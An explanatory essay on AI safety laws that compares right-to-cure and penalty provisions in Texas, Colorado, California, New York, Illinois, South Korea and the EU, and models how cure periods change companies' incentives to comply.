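# Correction before punishment: how AI safety laws should treat companies that break them in good faith

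## What it means to let a company fix a violation before penalising it

A right to cure is a legal rule that gives a company a fixed time to correct a violation after the enforcer gives notice. If the company corrects it in time, the enforcer may not seek a penalty. Texas has had such a rule for artificial intelligence since 1 January 2026, in chapter 552 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. California's law on the most powerful AI models, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has no right to cure, so the state's attorney general can sue over a violation that the company has already corrected. The Texas rule is a form of remediation-first enforcement, which starts with notice and time to correct and reserves penalties for companies that fail to do so. Punitive enforcement penalises a proven violation whether or not the company has since corrected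 it.

Legislators and lawyers disagree about whether correction should come before penalties in a new body of law that applies mainly to a few very rich companies. The best argument for correction first is probably that, while nobody yet knows exactly what a duty requires, the public gains more from a developer that quickly publishes what it left out than from one that pays a fine and spends two years in court over the wording. The best argument against it is that a company has little reason to comply before being notified of a violation if it can always comply afterwards. *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, a report from IAPP, the privacy profession's association, quotes Giovanni Capriglione, the legislator behind the Texas act, presenting correction as a promise to business: "as long as they fix the problem, they'll avoid penalties". *Strict AI Safety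 Rules Coming to Illinois*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes the opposing complaint that large technology companies police themselves and face "toothless consequences for noncompliance".

### What the laws require of developers

Most of the duties in American law on frontier models (the most compute-intensive ones) require companies to document information and disclose it. California's SB 53 puts the heaviest of these duties on large frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models. With each new model, they must publish a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents, such as an injury caused by loss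 of control over a model, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

Other states have followed with variations. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety protocols (Mondaq, *New York's RAISE Act*). Illinois adds a yearly independent audit from 2028 (National Law Review, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). In Congress, the pending FRONTIER Act would combine risk plans and incident reports with outside verification (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

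None of the three state laws lists in detail the safety measures a developer must take. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets the companies, which hold most of the expertise, choose their safety practices, but requires them to disclose the evidence. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded the law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank generally wary of regulation, also supports starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

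Under this design, a developer's own framework becomes binding on that developer, so the same action can break the law at one company and not at another. Many violations will also look like paperwork errors, at least from outside.

### One missing document, two endings

Suppose a large frontier developer releases a model on 1 March. California law requires it to publish, by that day, a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its own framework. The company publishes the rest of its report but leaves out the summary.

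The attorney general may not notice a violation. SB 53 has no systematic check on compliance, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Suppose an employee writes to the attorney general in May.

In a similar real case, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged in September 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times. OpenAI's framework of May 2026 committed it to placing each new model in a risk tier for four kinds of danger, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, *Fortune*, 2026) reports that the company then released models without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it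 complied, and pointed to the assessments it publishes under a different internal framework. So people can disagree even about a missing document, but in the invented case nobody does.

Under punitive enforcement, the attorney general files a civil action, and the company responds by posting the summary the next morning. The case continues because the violation was complete on 1 March and no provision of SB 53 erases it. The attorney general asks the court for a civil penalty, which is a sum paid to the state without a criminal conviction. Here it can reach $1 million per violation. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, so the company's lawyers will argue that the prompt correction made the omission less severe. That argument may well reduce the penalty, but it won't eliminate it.

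Attorneys general can often also seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. A company that disobeys one risks further punishment. An injunction could force the developer to publish the summary if it still refused. The Texas act expressly provides for injunctions, while the enforcement section of SB 53 mentions only the civil penalty.

Now suppose the Texas cure clause applied to the same duty. (This is hypothetical, since the Texas act contains no duty to publish a safety framework.) On 1 June the attorney general sends the company written notice of the provisions it has allegedly broken. The attorney general may not sue before the 60th day after that, which is 31 July. On 20 July the company publishes the summary. To complete the cure under the Texas clause, it must also give the attorney general a written statement that it has corrected the violation, supplied documents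 to show how, and changed its internal policies where necessary to prevent a repeat. It does so, and the case is over. The public has gone 141 days without the summary, and the company has paid no penalty.

If the company had let the 60 days run out, the attorney general could have sued, and the case would have gone on much as in the punitive version. If it had sent a statement the attorney general did not believe, the two sides would presumably have gone to court over whether the company had really fixed the violation.

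Good faith is an honest and reasonable attempt to comply, and an enforcer usually has to infer it from conduct such as prompt disclosure and full correction. SB 53 uses the idea narrowly. Its ban on false or misleading statements about risk exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators added that exemption while amending the bill and also lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

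The Texas cure clause has no good-faith condition. Most of the act's prohibitions on private companies apply only to intentional conduct, such as developing a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company that violated one of them on purpose therefore has the same 60 days to fix the violation as one that did so by mistake. The clause covers much more than the honest mistakes that defenders of cure periods tend to talk about.

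### Five arrangements that are easy to confuse

A right to cure binds the enforcer because it is part of the statute. If the Texas attorney general sued on day 30 of the 60-day cure period, or after a full cure, the company could ask the court to dismiss the case, regardless of the attorney general's opinion of the company. Texas legislators had already used nearly the same wording, with a 30-day period, in the state's privacy act, as Public.Law's *Tex. Bus. & Com. Code Section 541.154* shows.

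An attorney general can also choose to let a company fix a violation without penalty, but the company has no right to this leniency. California's attorney general could telephone the developer in May, accept the missing summary and close the file, since nothing in SB 53 obliges the attorney general to sue. The attorney general may also be lenient with one developer and sue the next, and may consider a company's size, its record and whether the omission looks deliberate. A change of office-holder can end the practice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas that month. A company in Texas that had relied on the outgoing attorney general's patience would have to start again with the new one, but it would keep its statutory 60 days to fix a violation unless the legislature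 repealed them.

During a grace period, the enforcer imposes no penalties, or reduced ones, on anyone for some months after a law takes effect. Companies get this relief without having to receive a notice or prove a correction. A grace period differs from a delayed duty. The Illinois act takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to publish a framework does not begin until 2028, so a developer does not violate the act by lacking a framework before then. During a grace period, the same developer would be in violation but would escape the penalty.

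With a reduced penalty for self-reporting, a company that discloses its violation before the enforcer finds it pays less than it otherwise would. Under a right to cure, by contrast, the time to fix a violation starts only when the enforcer gives notice, and a company that kept quiet is treated the same as one that would have confessed. The Texas act has a provision that resembles self-reporting, but the company doesn't have to tell the attorney general. It escapes liability if it discovers the violation through, for example, red-team testing, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults.

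A safe harbour protects a company that follows a recognised standard. The company may have no violation to fix, because it has complied with the law in another way. SB 53 has a safe harbour for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's reporting duties. A developer that declares it will follow that rule counts as compliant with the state duties to the extent that it meets the federal ones. Failing to meet the federal requirements is itself a violation.

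Texas protects companies that follow the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards body, but the extent of that protection is open to argument. In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, the lawyers Ferraro and Saber (2025) describe substantial compliance with the framework as a defence in its own right. The statute's wording seems narrower, because it protects a company that both follows the framework and discovers the violation through an internal review.

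A single law can contain several of these arrangements. Ferraro and Saber conclude that the Texas act makes it easy to investigate a company and difficult to penalise one, and the right to cure is only part of the reason. Measuring what the cure clause does by itself would require separating its effect from that of the act's defences.

### Breaches that a company can undo, and breaches that it cannot

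This approach assumes that the company can correct the fault. A rough test is whether the correction puts the people the duty protects in the position they would have been in if the company had complied on time.

A company that failed to publish a required safety framework can almost fully correct the violation by publishing it. Researchers, journalists and officials can then read the framework and hold the company to it. They will have lost some months, but the loss is small if nothing happened in that time.

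A late warning is harder to fix. The company can file the report and improve its procedures for next time, but it can't restore the lost time. Suppose a developer discovers a critical safety incident and reports it on day 40, 25 days after the deadline. The Office of Emergency Services can still use the facts, but it has lost 25 days in which it could have acted on them. A late 24-hour warning can lose all its value, since a warning of imminent danger is of little use once the danger has arrived.

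Harm from a release is even harder to reverse. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if copies of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are already on other people's machines, it cannot recall them or undo an attack carried out with them. In such cases, a waiting period may itself cause harm. The Texas attorney general cannot bring any action under the act before the 60th day, and on a plain reading that includes an action for an injunction to stop an ongoing violation.

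Many violations can be only partly fixed. Suppose a developer's framework promises a particular test before release, but the developer skips it and runs it three months later. The company and the public were lucky if the result is reassuring, but otherwise people have been using a dangerous model for three months, and the late test can't undo that. A missed audit can also be done late, but the auditor may find it hard to reconstruct what the company's controls were a year earlier.

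Even a missing summary may be hard to cure. If the company did the assessment but failed to post the summary, it can cure the violation in an afternoon. But it may never have done the assessment. An enforcer cannot tell which happened from the company's website, which is a good reason to demand proof of how the company cured the violation as well as the summary itself.

Texas legislators recognised that some violations cannot be fixed. A company faces a civil penalty of $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the court finds "uncurable", compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable one that it left uncorrected. But chapter 552 doesn't define either term, so a judge will have to decide whether a late report or a skipped test is curable.

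## What AI laws and bills say about curing violations

Of the American states compared here, only Texas and Colorado have AI laws that give companies a right to cure. Both laws cover a wide range of ordinary businesses. California's and Illinois's laws on frontier models have no such right, and New York's appears to have none either. In South Korea and the European Union, officials can ask for a correction before they impose a fine, but the rules differ substantially from an American cure clause.

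### Texas: 60 days, with no end date

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA, 2025) applies to anyone who does business in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system there. It has no revenue threshold. For private companies, the act mostly forbids building AI systems for certain purposes, such as encouraging people to harm themselves or commit crimes. The Senate passed the bill 31–0, and the House approved the final version 121–17.

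If a software company deliberately sets its tenant-screening tool to reject applicants of one religion, a rejected applicant can complain through the attorney general's website. The complaint lets the attorney general issue a civil investigative demand, which compels the company to hand over information before any lawsuit. The attorney general can ask about the tool's purpose, training data, performance metrics and known limitations. The act gave the attorney general until 1 September 2026 to put the complaint form online, eight months after the prohibitions took effect.

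If the attorney general concludes that the company broke the law, the company receives a notice and has the 60-day period already described to cure the violation. The act does not define "cure", so it is unclear what the company in this example would have to do. It could argue that switching off the religious filter is enough, because that stops the violation. But the applicants it rejected have probably lost the flats, and the attorney general might want it to reconsider their applications. The Texas privacy act has a similarly worded cure clause, but according to Public.Law it also requires the company to tell the affected consumer that it has dealt with the violation, if it has the consumer's contact details. The AI act has no such requirement, so the rejected applicants may never find out.

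A company that does not cure a violation faces the penalties described above for curable and uncurable violations. It can also owe $2,000 to $40,000 for each day the violation continues, and this daily penalty matters most for a rich company. If the screening company ignored the notice and left the filter on for another 90 days, the daily penalty for those days alone would total $180,000 to $3.6 million. At the top rate, it would take 25 days to reach $1 million, the most that California can charge for one frontier-model violation. The act does not specify whether the daily penalty starts when the violation begins, when the notice arrives or when the cure period ends.

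The penalty for breaching the written statement looks too low. A company that falsely claims to have fixed a violation risks $10,000 to $12,000, no more than it would risk by not fixing a curable violation. Daily penalties would presumably continue if the violation did, but that would be true without the false claim too. A company that doubts anyone will check therefore has little to lose by sending a false statement.

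A court distinguishes curable from uncurable violations only when it sets the penalty, after the 60 days have passed and the attorney general has sued. A company that receives a notice therefore has to guess whether any correction will protect it.

The clause makes no exception for repeat offenders. A company that cures a violation and later repeats it appears to get another 60 days, although the attorney general might argue that the second violation shows the company's earlier statement about policy changes was false. The right to cure also has no expiration date.

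Several other provisions protect a company that ends up in court. The judge must presume that the company used reasonable care unless the attorney general proves otherwise, and the attorney general cannot collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed. Good faith appears only in a procedural provision, which lets a defendant ask for a faster hearing if it believes in good faith that it has not broken the law. After a court finds a violation, a state agency that licenses the company can suspend its licence or fine it up to $100,000 more, but only if the attorney general recommends further action.

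### Colorado: 60 days, until 2030

Colorado's right to cure is narrower and temporary. It comes from SB 26-189, which replaced a broader 2024 AI act. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the earlier act on free-speech grounds, and National Law Review suggests that the lawsuit is part of why the replacement requires less of companies. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), senators introduced the bill on 1 May 2026 and the governor signed it on 14 May, after votes of 34–1 in the Senate and 57–6 in the House. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Attorney General.

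The law covers software that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people, for example in hiring, housing, lending, insurance and health care. Developers must give technical documentation to their customers, which the law calls deployers. Deployers must tell people when they use such software and, if a decision goes against someone, explain the software's role within 30 days. That person can then ask for corrections to wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, for a human to reconsider the decision.

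The text that the Colorado General Assembly enacted includes both the 60-day cure period and the 2030 end date. If the attorney general thinks a violation can be cured, they must send the company a notice of violation before taking enforcement action. The company has 60 days from receiving the notice to cure the violation, and the attorney general may sue if it doesn't.

Unlike in Texas, the attorney general in Colorado decides at the start whether a violation is curable, and can sue at once over one that is not. This avoids a pointless wait, but it also gives the attorney general more control over who gets a chance to cure.

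In Colorado, a company has no right to a cure period if the attorney general can show that it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The same exception would leave almost no right to cure in Texas, where most of the prohibitions on private companies require intent. Colorado's duties are easier to break by accident. For example, an employer might reject 200 applicants with the help of a scoring tool and forget to send the required explanations. It could send them late and offer human review, but it might have filled the jobs by then.

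Colorado's act doesn't require a written statement like the one in Texas or specify what evidence a company must give, so the attorney general will have to decide what counts as a cure, perhaps by making rules under the act. It is also unclear whether a company that cures a violation can still be sued. A Colorado General Assembly (2026) fiscal note of 6 May says that such a company would avoid civil penalties but could still face an injunction against future violations. The enacted cure provisions do not contain that rule. They let the attorney general sue a company that fails to cure, which implies that a company that succeeds can't be sued at all, but they do not expressly prohibit a lawsuit.

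The maximum penalty is $20,000 per violation, according to National Law Review. California's is $1 million, but how the two compare depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 200 applicants who received no explanation counts as a separate violation, the employer's maximum is $4 million.

From 2028, the attorney general must report to legislators every January on how many cure periods the office offered, how many companies missed them and how often no cure was possible. Legislators should receive two reports before the whole subsection is repealed on 1 January 2030. The repeal will end the right to cure, the reporting duty and a provision that lets courts reduce penalties when a company promptly cures a violation that emerges during an existing case. After that, a company that corrects its mistake will have to rely on the attorney general's discretion or on general law.

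Colorado doesn't seem to expect much enforcement work at first. The act gives the state's law department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, on the assumption that the department will need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

### South Korea: a grace period outside the statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the act, announced that it would hold off on fines for at least a year while companies learned the rules. This grace period is government enforcement policy and is not written into the act, so the ministry can presumably extend or end it without going back to the legislature.

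The act also permanently puts correction before punishment for most duties, including the safety duties on the most compute-intensive models. The ministry cannot fine a company for the original violation of these duties, but it can order the company to stop or correct the conduct and fine it for disobeying. Without first ordering a correction, the ministry can fine a company that fails to tell users they are dealing with AI, or a foreign company that fails to appoint a required representative in Korea. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000.

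For a safety violation, this works much like a right to cure, because a company that obeys the order pays no fine for the period before it. It may be more generous than the Texas rule, since a company that disobeys the order risks at most a fine that is very small for a large AI developer.

### California: no cure, but a smaller penalty

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, California's penalty provision for frontier developers, neither requires advance notice nor gives a company time to cure a violation. A company can be penalized for not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited misleading statement, not reporting an incident or not following its own safety framework, and only the attorney general can sue.

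AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the act in an online archive of AI laws, limits the civil penalty to large frontier developers. Smaller developers that train frontier models must also publish basic information about them, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading claims about catastrophic risk, but they do not face this penalty, however serious the violation.

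The good-faith exemption for statements requires both honesty and reasonable care. Suppose a developer tests its model extensively and announces that the model cannot give expert help with biological weapons, but an outside researcher later shows that it can. The developer would have a strong claim to the exemption. If it had honestly made the same announcement without running any tests, it probably would not have been reasonable. The exemption would not cover a developer that filed an incident report late because it honestly misread the deadline, since a late report is not a misleading statement.

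SB 53 lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more about the incident, and lets a large developer change its safety framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Neither provision forgives an earlier violation, so a company that skipped a test its framework promised would still have broken the law even if it later removed the promise.

An early California Assembly analysis of the bill describes a civil penalty of unspecified size. A second Assembly analysis shows that the amendments that later cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million also made the bill less strict in other ways. They limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept companies' assessments of risks from internal use confidential.

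For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large frontier developer, the cut reduced the maximum penalty from 2% of revenue to 0.2%. For the biggest developers, the new maximum is a far smaller share. A company that failed to get a cure period might reasonably accept a low cap instead, since either one limits the cost of an honest mistake. But if a company refuses to comply, a right to cure stops protecting it when the time runs out, while a low cap protects it for as long as it refuses, unless a court finds further violations.

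### New York and Illinois: higher penalties for later violations

New York similarly reduced the penalties in its RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in 2025 had maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with legislators on changes, which they enacted in 2026. The maximums are now $1 million and $3 million, and the amended act closely follows California's law. It appears to keep California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith, but to have no right to cure.

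Illinois enacted its own version, SB 315, a few months later. The General Assembly adopted it on 29 May 2026 and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that only five senators voted against it. Company opposition therefore cannot have been much of an obstacle to passing a frontier law without a cure period, at least in Illinois.

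The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same maximum penalties as New York's law and no right to cure. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, and the act adds failing to get an independent audit to the list of violations. It copies California's good-faith exemption almost word for word.

A first violation carries a lower maximum penalty than later ones, but it is not excused. A developer that publishes an incomplete report for the first time can pay up to $1 million, even if it completes the report the next day. If it does the same with its next model, the limit is $3 million. Under the Texas clause, by contrast, a developer that cured both violations would pay nothing.

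Under one part of the Illinois act, the amount a company pays depends on how quickly it corrects a fault. From January 2027, a large frontier developer must file a statement with the state's emergency management agency giving its owners, addresses and contacts. After notice and a hearing, the agency can charge $1,000 for each day that a company fails to file the statement or correct false information in it. The charge stops growing when the company makes the correction, but the notice does not give it a free period to cure.

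The yearly audits could also lead to corrections before anyone sues. From 2028 an auditor must describe any material departure from the act's requirements on frameworks and disclosure, explain it and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted report and send it to the attorney general. However, Illinois legislators did not give immunity even to companies that follow every recommendation, and the attorney general can use the report to look for violations.

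### The European Union: large fines and room to negotiate

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive body, much more discretion than any of the American laws give an attorney general. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks, apply to the companies that provide them in the EU. The act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning those with the greatest potential for large-scale harm.

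The Commission can demand documents from a provider and evaluate its model. Under Article 93 it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during the dialogue to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

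Binding commitments can leave a company in much the same position as a successful cure, with the problem fixed and no fine. But the Commission doesn't have to open a dialogue or accept an offer, and the act sets no standard period for making one. The commitments also create obligations for the future, whereas a cure in Texas mainly deals with the past violation.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that has broken the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for withholding information, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

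When the Commission sets a fine, it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and whether the fine is proportionate. It must also take account of commitments the provider made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. A quick correction should reduce the fine by shortening the violation, but the Commission can still impose one. Before it does, it must give the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. A provider that fixes the fault at that stage is still liable for the earlier breach.

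The duties on providers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those providers began a year later. Companies could sign the Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, which sets out ways to meet those duties. The Commission promised that if a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would treat it as acting in good faith during the first year and help it reach full compliance, rather than treat it as having broken its commitments.

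The promise gave signatories limited extra protection, because the Commission could not yet fine anyone. It probably mattered most to signatories worried that the Commission would later penalise them for faults from the first year. Meta, which refused to sign the code, had no such assurance but also benefited from the delay in fines. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine signatories and non-signatories alike.

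### Two proposals in Congress

Neither of the main federal proposals on this question has become law. The FRONTIER Act would let the federal government issue emergency orders to a developer, which would first have a chance to cure the problem unless the risk was too imminent to wait.

None of the state laws makes the cure period depend on urgency in this way. Texas makes the attorney general wait 60 days whether the violation is a missing notice or a chatbot that encourages suicide. Colorado's attorney general can skip the wait if no cure is possible, but a curable violation can still be dangerous until it is fixed. The FRONTIER Act's exception handles that case better. Its effect would depend heavily on who decides that a risk is imminent and how quickly a developer could challenge that decision in court.

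A bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner relies on penalties that accumulate daily, which reward quick correction without forgiving the violation. At a hypothetical rate of $50,000 a day, a developer that published a missing report after 10 days would owe $500,000, and one that waited 100 days would owe $5 million. Under a right to cure, neither would owe anything if the enforcer's notice arrived on day 95.

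Daily penalties work less well when a violation does its damage at once. If a developer fails to warn the authorities of an imminent danger and the harm occurs the next morning, the number of days in violation is a poor measure of how serious the failure was. A law that relied on daily penalties would also need a substantial fixed penalty.

### Which laws give companies time to cure

The table compares the enacted laws. The American figures are limits for each violation unless the table gives a daily rate.

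| Law | Who it covers | Right to cure | Cure period and end date | Proof of cure | Maximum penalty | Good-faith clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, TRAIGA | Companies of any size that develop or deploy AI in Texas, or do business there | Yes | 60 days from notice; no end date | Written statement, documents and any necessary policy changes | $12,000 if curable; $200,000 if uncurable; $40,000 a day if continuing | Faster hearing for a defendant that believes it complied |
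| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Developers and users of software that influences important decisions about people | Yes, if the attorney general thinks a cure is possible; none for knowing or repeated violations | 60 days from receipt of notice; ends 1 January 2030 | Not specified | $20,000 | None in the cure provisions |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | AI businesses serving the Korean market | Not by name, but most fines require a disobeyed order | Set by the order; separate grace period of at least a year from January 2026 | Compliance with the order | 30 million won | None in the fines provision |
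| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers; penalties only for large ones | No | None | None | $1 million | Reasonable statements made in good faith |
| New York, RAISE Act | Mainly large frontier developers | Apparently not | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Apparently as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers; main penalties only for large ones | No | None | None | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for faulty disclosure statements | Reasonable statements made in good faith |
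| EU, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | No, but the Commission may accept commitments | None fixed | The Commission decides | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in Article 101; first-year promise to code signatories |

The American laws that give companies a right to cure are the ones with broad coverage. Texas and Colorado regulate many small companies that may never have employed a lawyer who knows about AI, and such a company may learn what it has to do only when it gets a first notice. The frontier laws reserve their main penalties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to find out in advance. It makes sense to be more patient with the small companies.

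That may not be why legislators drew the line there. Texas already had similar wording in its privacy act, and New York and Illinois borrowed much of their frontier laws from California, so the rows in the table are not all independent decisions. The Texas AI act also gives the largest AI developers the same 60 days as everyone else, which is hard to explain as a concession to small business.

The laws without a right to cure are not all harsher in practice. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would risk 0.005% of it for a single violation in California. If it expected to be slow in complying, it might prefer that to the Texas rule, because Texas can keep adding penalties of up to $40,000 a day. The EU is the only jurisdiction in the table where a single violation could cost such a company a noticeable share of its revenue, and even there the Commission can accept commitments instead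 of imposing a fine.

These texts also don't show how often enforcers will choose to be lenient, or which violations Texas judges will accept as curable. From 2028, Colorado's reports will give some numbers, including how many companies failed to fix violations within their cure periods, but they will not count the companies that put off complying because they expected a notice first.

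## How a right to cure changes a company's incentives

A right to cure lowers the expected cost of breaking the law, and how much this matters depends on the fine it replaces. A $1 million fine gives a very large developer hardly more reason to comply than a notice does. But a right to cure can remove nearly all the deterrent effect of a fine set as a percentage of turnover. A small company that cannot tell what a vague rule requires may go ahead with a useful project only if it has a right to cure.

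### What a violation costs the company

Most economic work on enforcement starts from *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), an essay first published in 1968. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time and resources, after accounting for the punishment and the chance of conviction. If they are indifferent to risk, a 10% chance of a $10 million fine deters them as much as a 50% chance of a $2 million fine.

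Suppose a company gains g by violating a rule, and the enforcer catches it with probability p. It then pays a fine F and also has to correct the violation, which costs c. Its expected cost is:

p × (F + c)

With a right to cure, the company corrects the violation in time and pays no fine, so the expected cost falls to:

p × c

A company that cares only about money will violate the rule whenever g is larger than the expected cost.

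Take a hypothetical developer with a turnover of $70 billion. It can gain $50 million by releasing a model before it finishes a risk assessment that its safety framework promised. There is a 30% chance that the enforcer finds out, and doing the assessment late would cost $5 million. The expected cost of the violation is then:

- $1.8 million if the fine is $1 million, since 0.3 × ($1 million + $5 million) = $1.8 million;
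- $631.5 million if the fine is 3% of turnover, or $2.1 billion;
- $1.5 million if the company has a right to cure.

Without a right to cure, the developer complies only if it faces the 3% fine. Adding the right to the law with the $1 million fine saves the developer $300,000 on average but doesn't change its decision, because that fine was already too small to deter the violation. Adding it to the law with the 3% fine saves the developer $630 million and makes the violation profitable, so the fine no longer deters it.

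To deter this developer, a fine would have to exceed g/p − c, which is about $162 million. That is far above the maximum for a single violation in any of the American frontier laws, but it is only 0.23% of the developer's annual turnover, or about 20 hours of revenue. At the top Texas rate of $40,000 a day, a continuing violation would have to last 11 years for the penalties to reach that amount. A fine at the EU's 3% limit would be about 13 times the amount needed.

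Company size affects the formula only through the gain from a violation. A $1 million fine with a 30% chance of detection would deter a company of any size from a violation worth $100,000. But a company with more customers usually gains more by releasing a model early, so a maximum fine set in dollars deters less as companies grow. A maximum set as a percentage of turnover rises with their revenue. It also allows an enormous fine for a violation that gained a rich company very little, unless the enforcer has to keep the fine proportionate.

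Catching more violators would not help much if the fine is small. Even if the enforcer caught every violation, this developer would pay $6 million under the $1 million fine and $5 million under a right to cure, and would still profit from the violation. With the 3% fine, a detection rate of 2.4% is enough to deter it. Becker noted that a state can save money by catching few offenders and punishing them heavily, but that judges and juries may then be unwilling to convict.

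These calculations leave out bad publicity, which could change the result for low fines. If a public lawsuit cost the developer more than about $161 million in lost business, the law with the $1 million fine would deter it. A right to cure handled entirely by private letter would remove that deterrent too. The case against cure periods in laws with low fines is therefore stronger if developers fear lawsuits more than penalties.

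The cost of curing a violation, c, also doesn't depend on how much harm the violation caused. Filing a late incident report might take a lawyer an afternoon, even if people died because the warning came late. A right to cure therefore gives companies the least reason to avoid the violations that are cheapest to correct, however much damage those violations do.

### When a large fine stops useful work

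So far we have assumed that the company knows exactly what the law requires. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, examined what happens when it does not. In their model, a company chooses how much risk to impose on others and learns only afterwards how much the court allows. If it exceeded that limit, it pays for all the harm.

This uncertainty affects the company in two opposite ways. It might escape liability altogether, which encourages it to take too much risk. But each extra precaution also makes it less likely that the company will have to pay anything, which encourages it to take too little. At the level of risk that is best for society, the company's expected gain from taking slightly more risk is:

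(1 − q) × L′ − q′ × L

Here q is the chance that the court finds the company liable, L is the harm it would then pay for, and q′ and L′ are the rates at which q and L rise as the company takes more risk. If the result is negative, the company is more cautious than it should be. This is most likely when the payment is large and a small change in behaviour greatly alters the chance of having to pay.

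Suppose an honest small firm has a project worth $2 million. It tries to follow a vague rule but has a 10% chance of misreading it. A misreading carries a $30 million fine and would cost $0.5 million to correct. If the enforcer catches every misreading, the firm's expected cost is 0.1 × $30.5 million, or $3.05 million, so it abandons the project. With a right to cure, the firm pays only for the correction, so its expected cost is $50,000 and it proceeds.

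The small firm's decision depends heavily on the assumption that the enforcer catches every misreading. At the 30% detection rate assumed for the large developer, the small firm would expect to pay $915,000 under the fine and would go ahead anyway. It gives up the project only if the enforcer catches at least about two-thirds of misreadings.

A low maximum fine would also protect this firm. If the fine were $1 million, the expected cost would be $150,000, and the firm would proceed even without a right to cure. So a right to cure helps honest firms most under laws with large fines, where it also weakens deterrence most.

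People have long worried that large fines discourage useful activity. *Activity-Generating Regulation* cites a 1970 remark by Calabresi that where errors are likely, too large a fine might lead people to give up driving for fear of a wrongful penalty. Rousseau (2009), in *The use of warnings in the presence of errors*, modelled environmental inspectors who sometimes measure emissions wrongly. In the model, warnings reduced the number of wrongful prosecutions and made firms with low compliance costs less overcautious, but left firms with medium costs too little reason to comply.

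If the harm is irreversible, abandoning the project may be the right outcome. Suppose each misreading by the small firm would do $50 million of permanent damage. The expected damage is $5 million, more than the project is worth, so the public is better off if the fine deters the firm. A right to cure would lead the firm to go ahead with the project without reducing the damage.

Calfee and Craswell also considered a penalty that covers only the harm beyond what a compliant company would have caused. A company that barely breaks the rule then owes very little, so it has no reason to be overcautious, but it is still tempted to take too much risk because it might escape liability. An AI law could apply the same idea by setting larger fines the further a company departs from the rule. That would spare most honest firms without excusing deliberate violators. However, a court would have to measure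 how far the company had departed, which is hard when the duty is vague and nobody agrees what full compliance requires.

### Charging less for a confession

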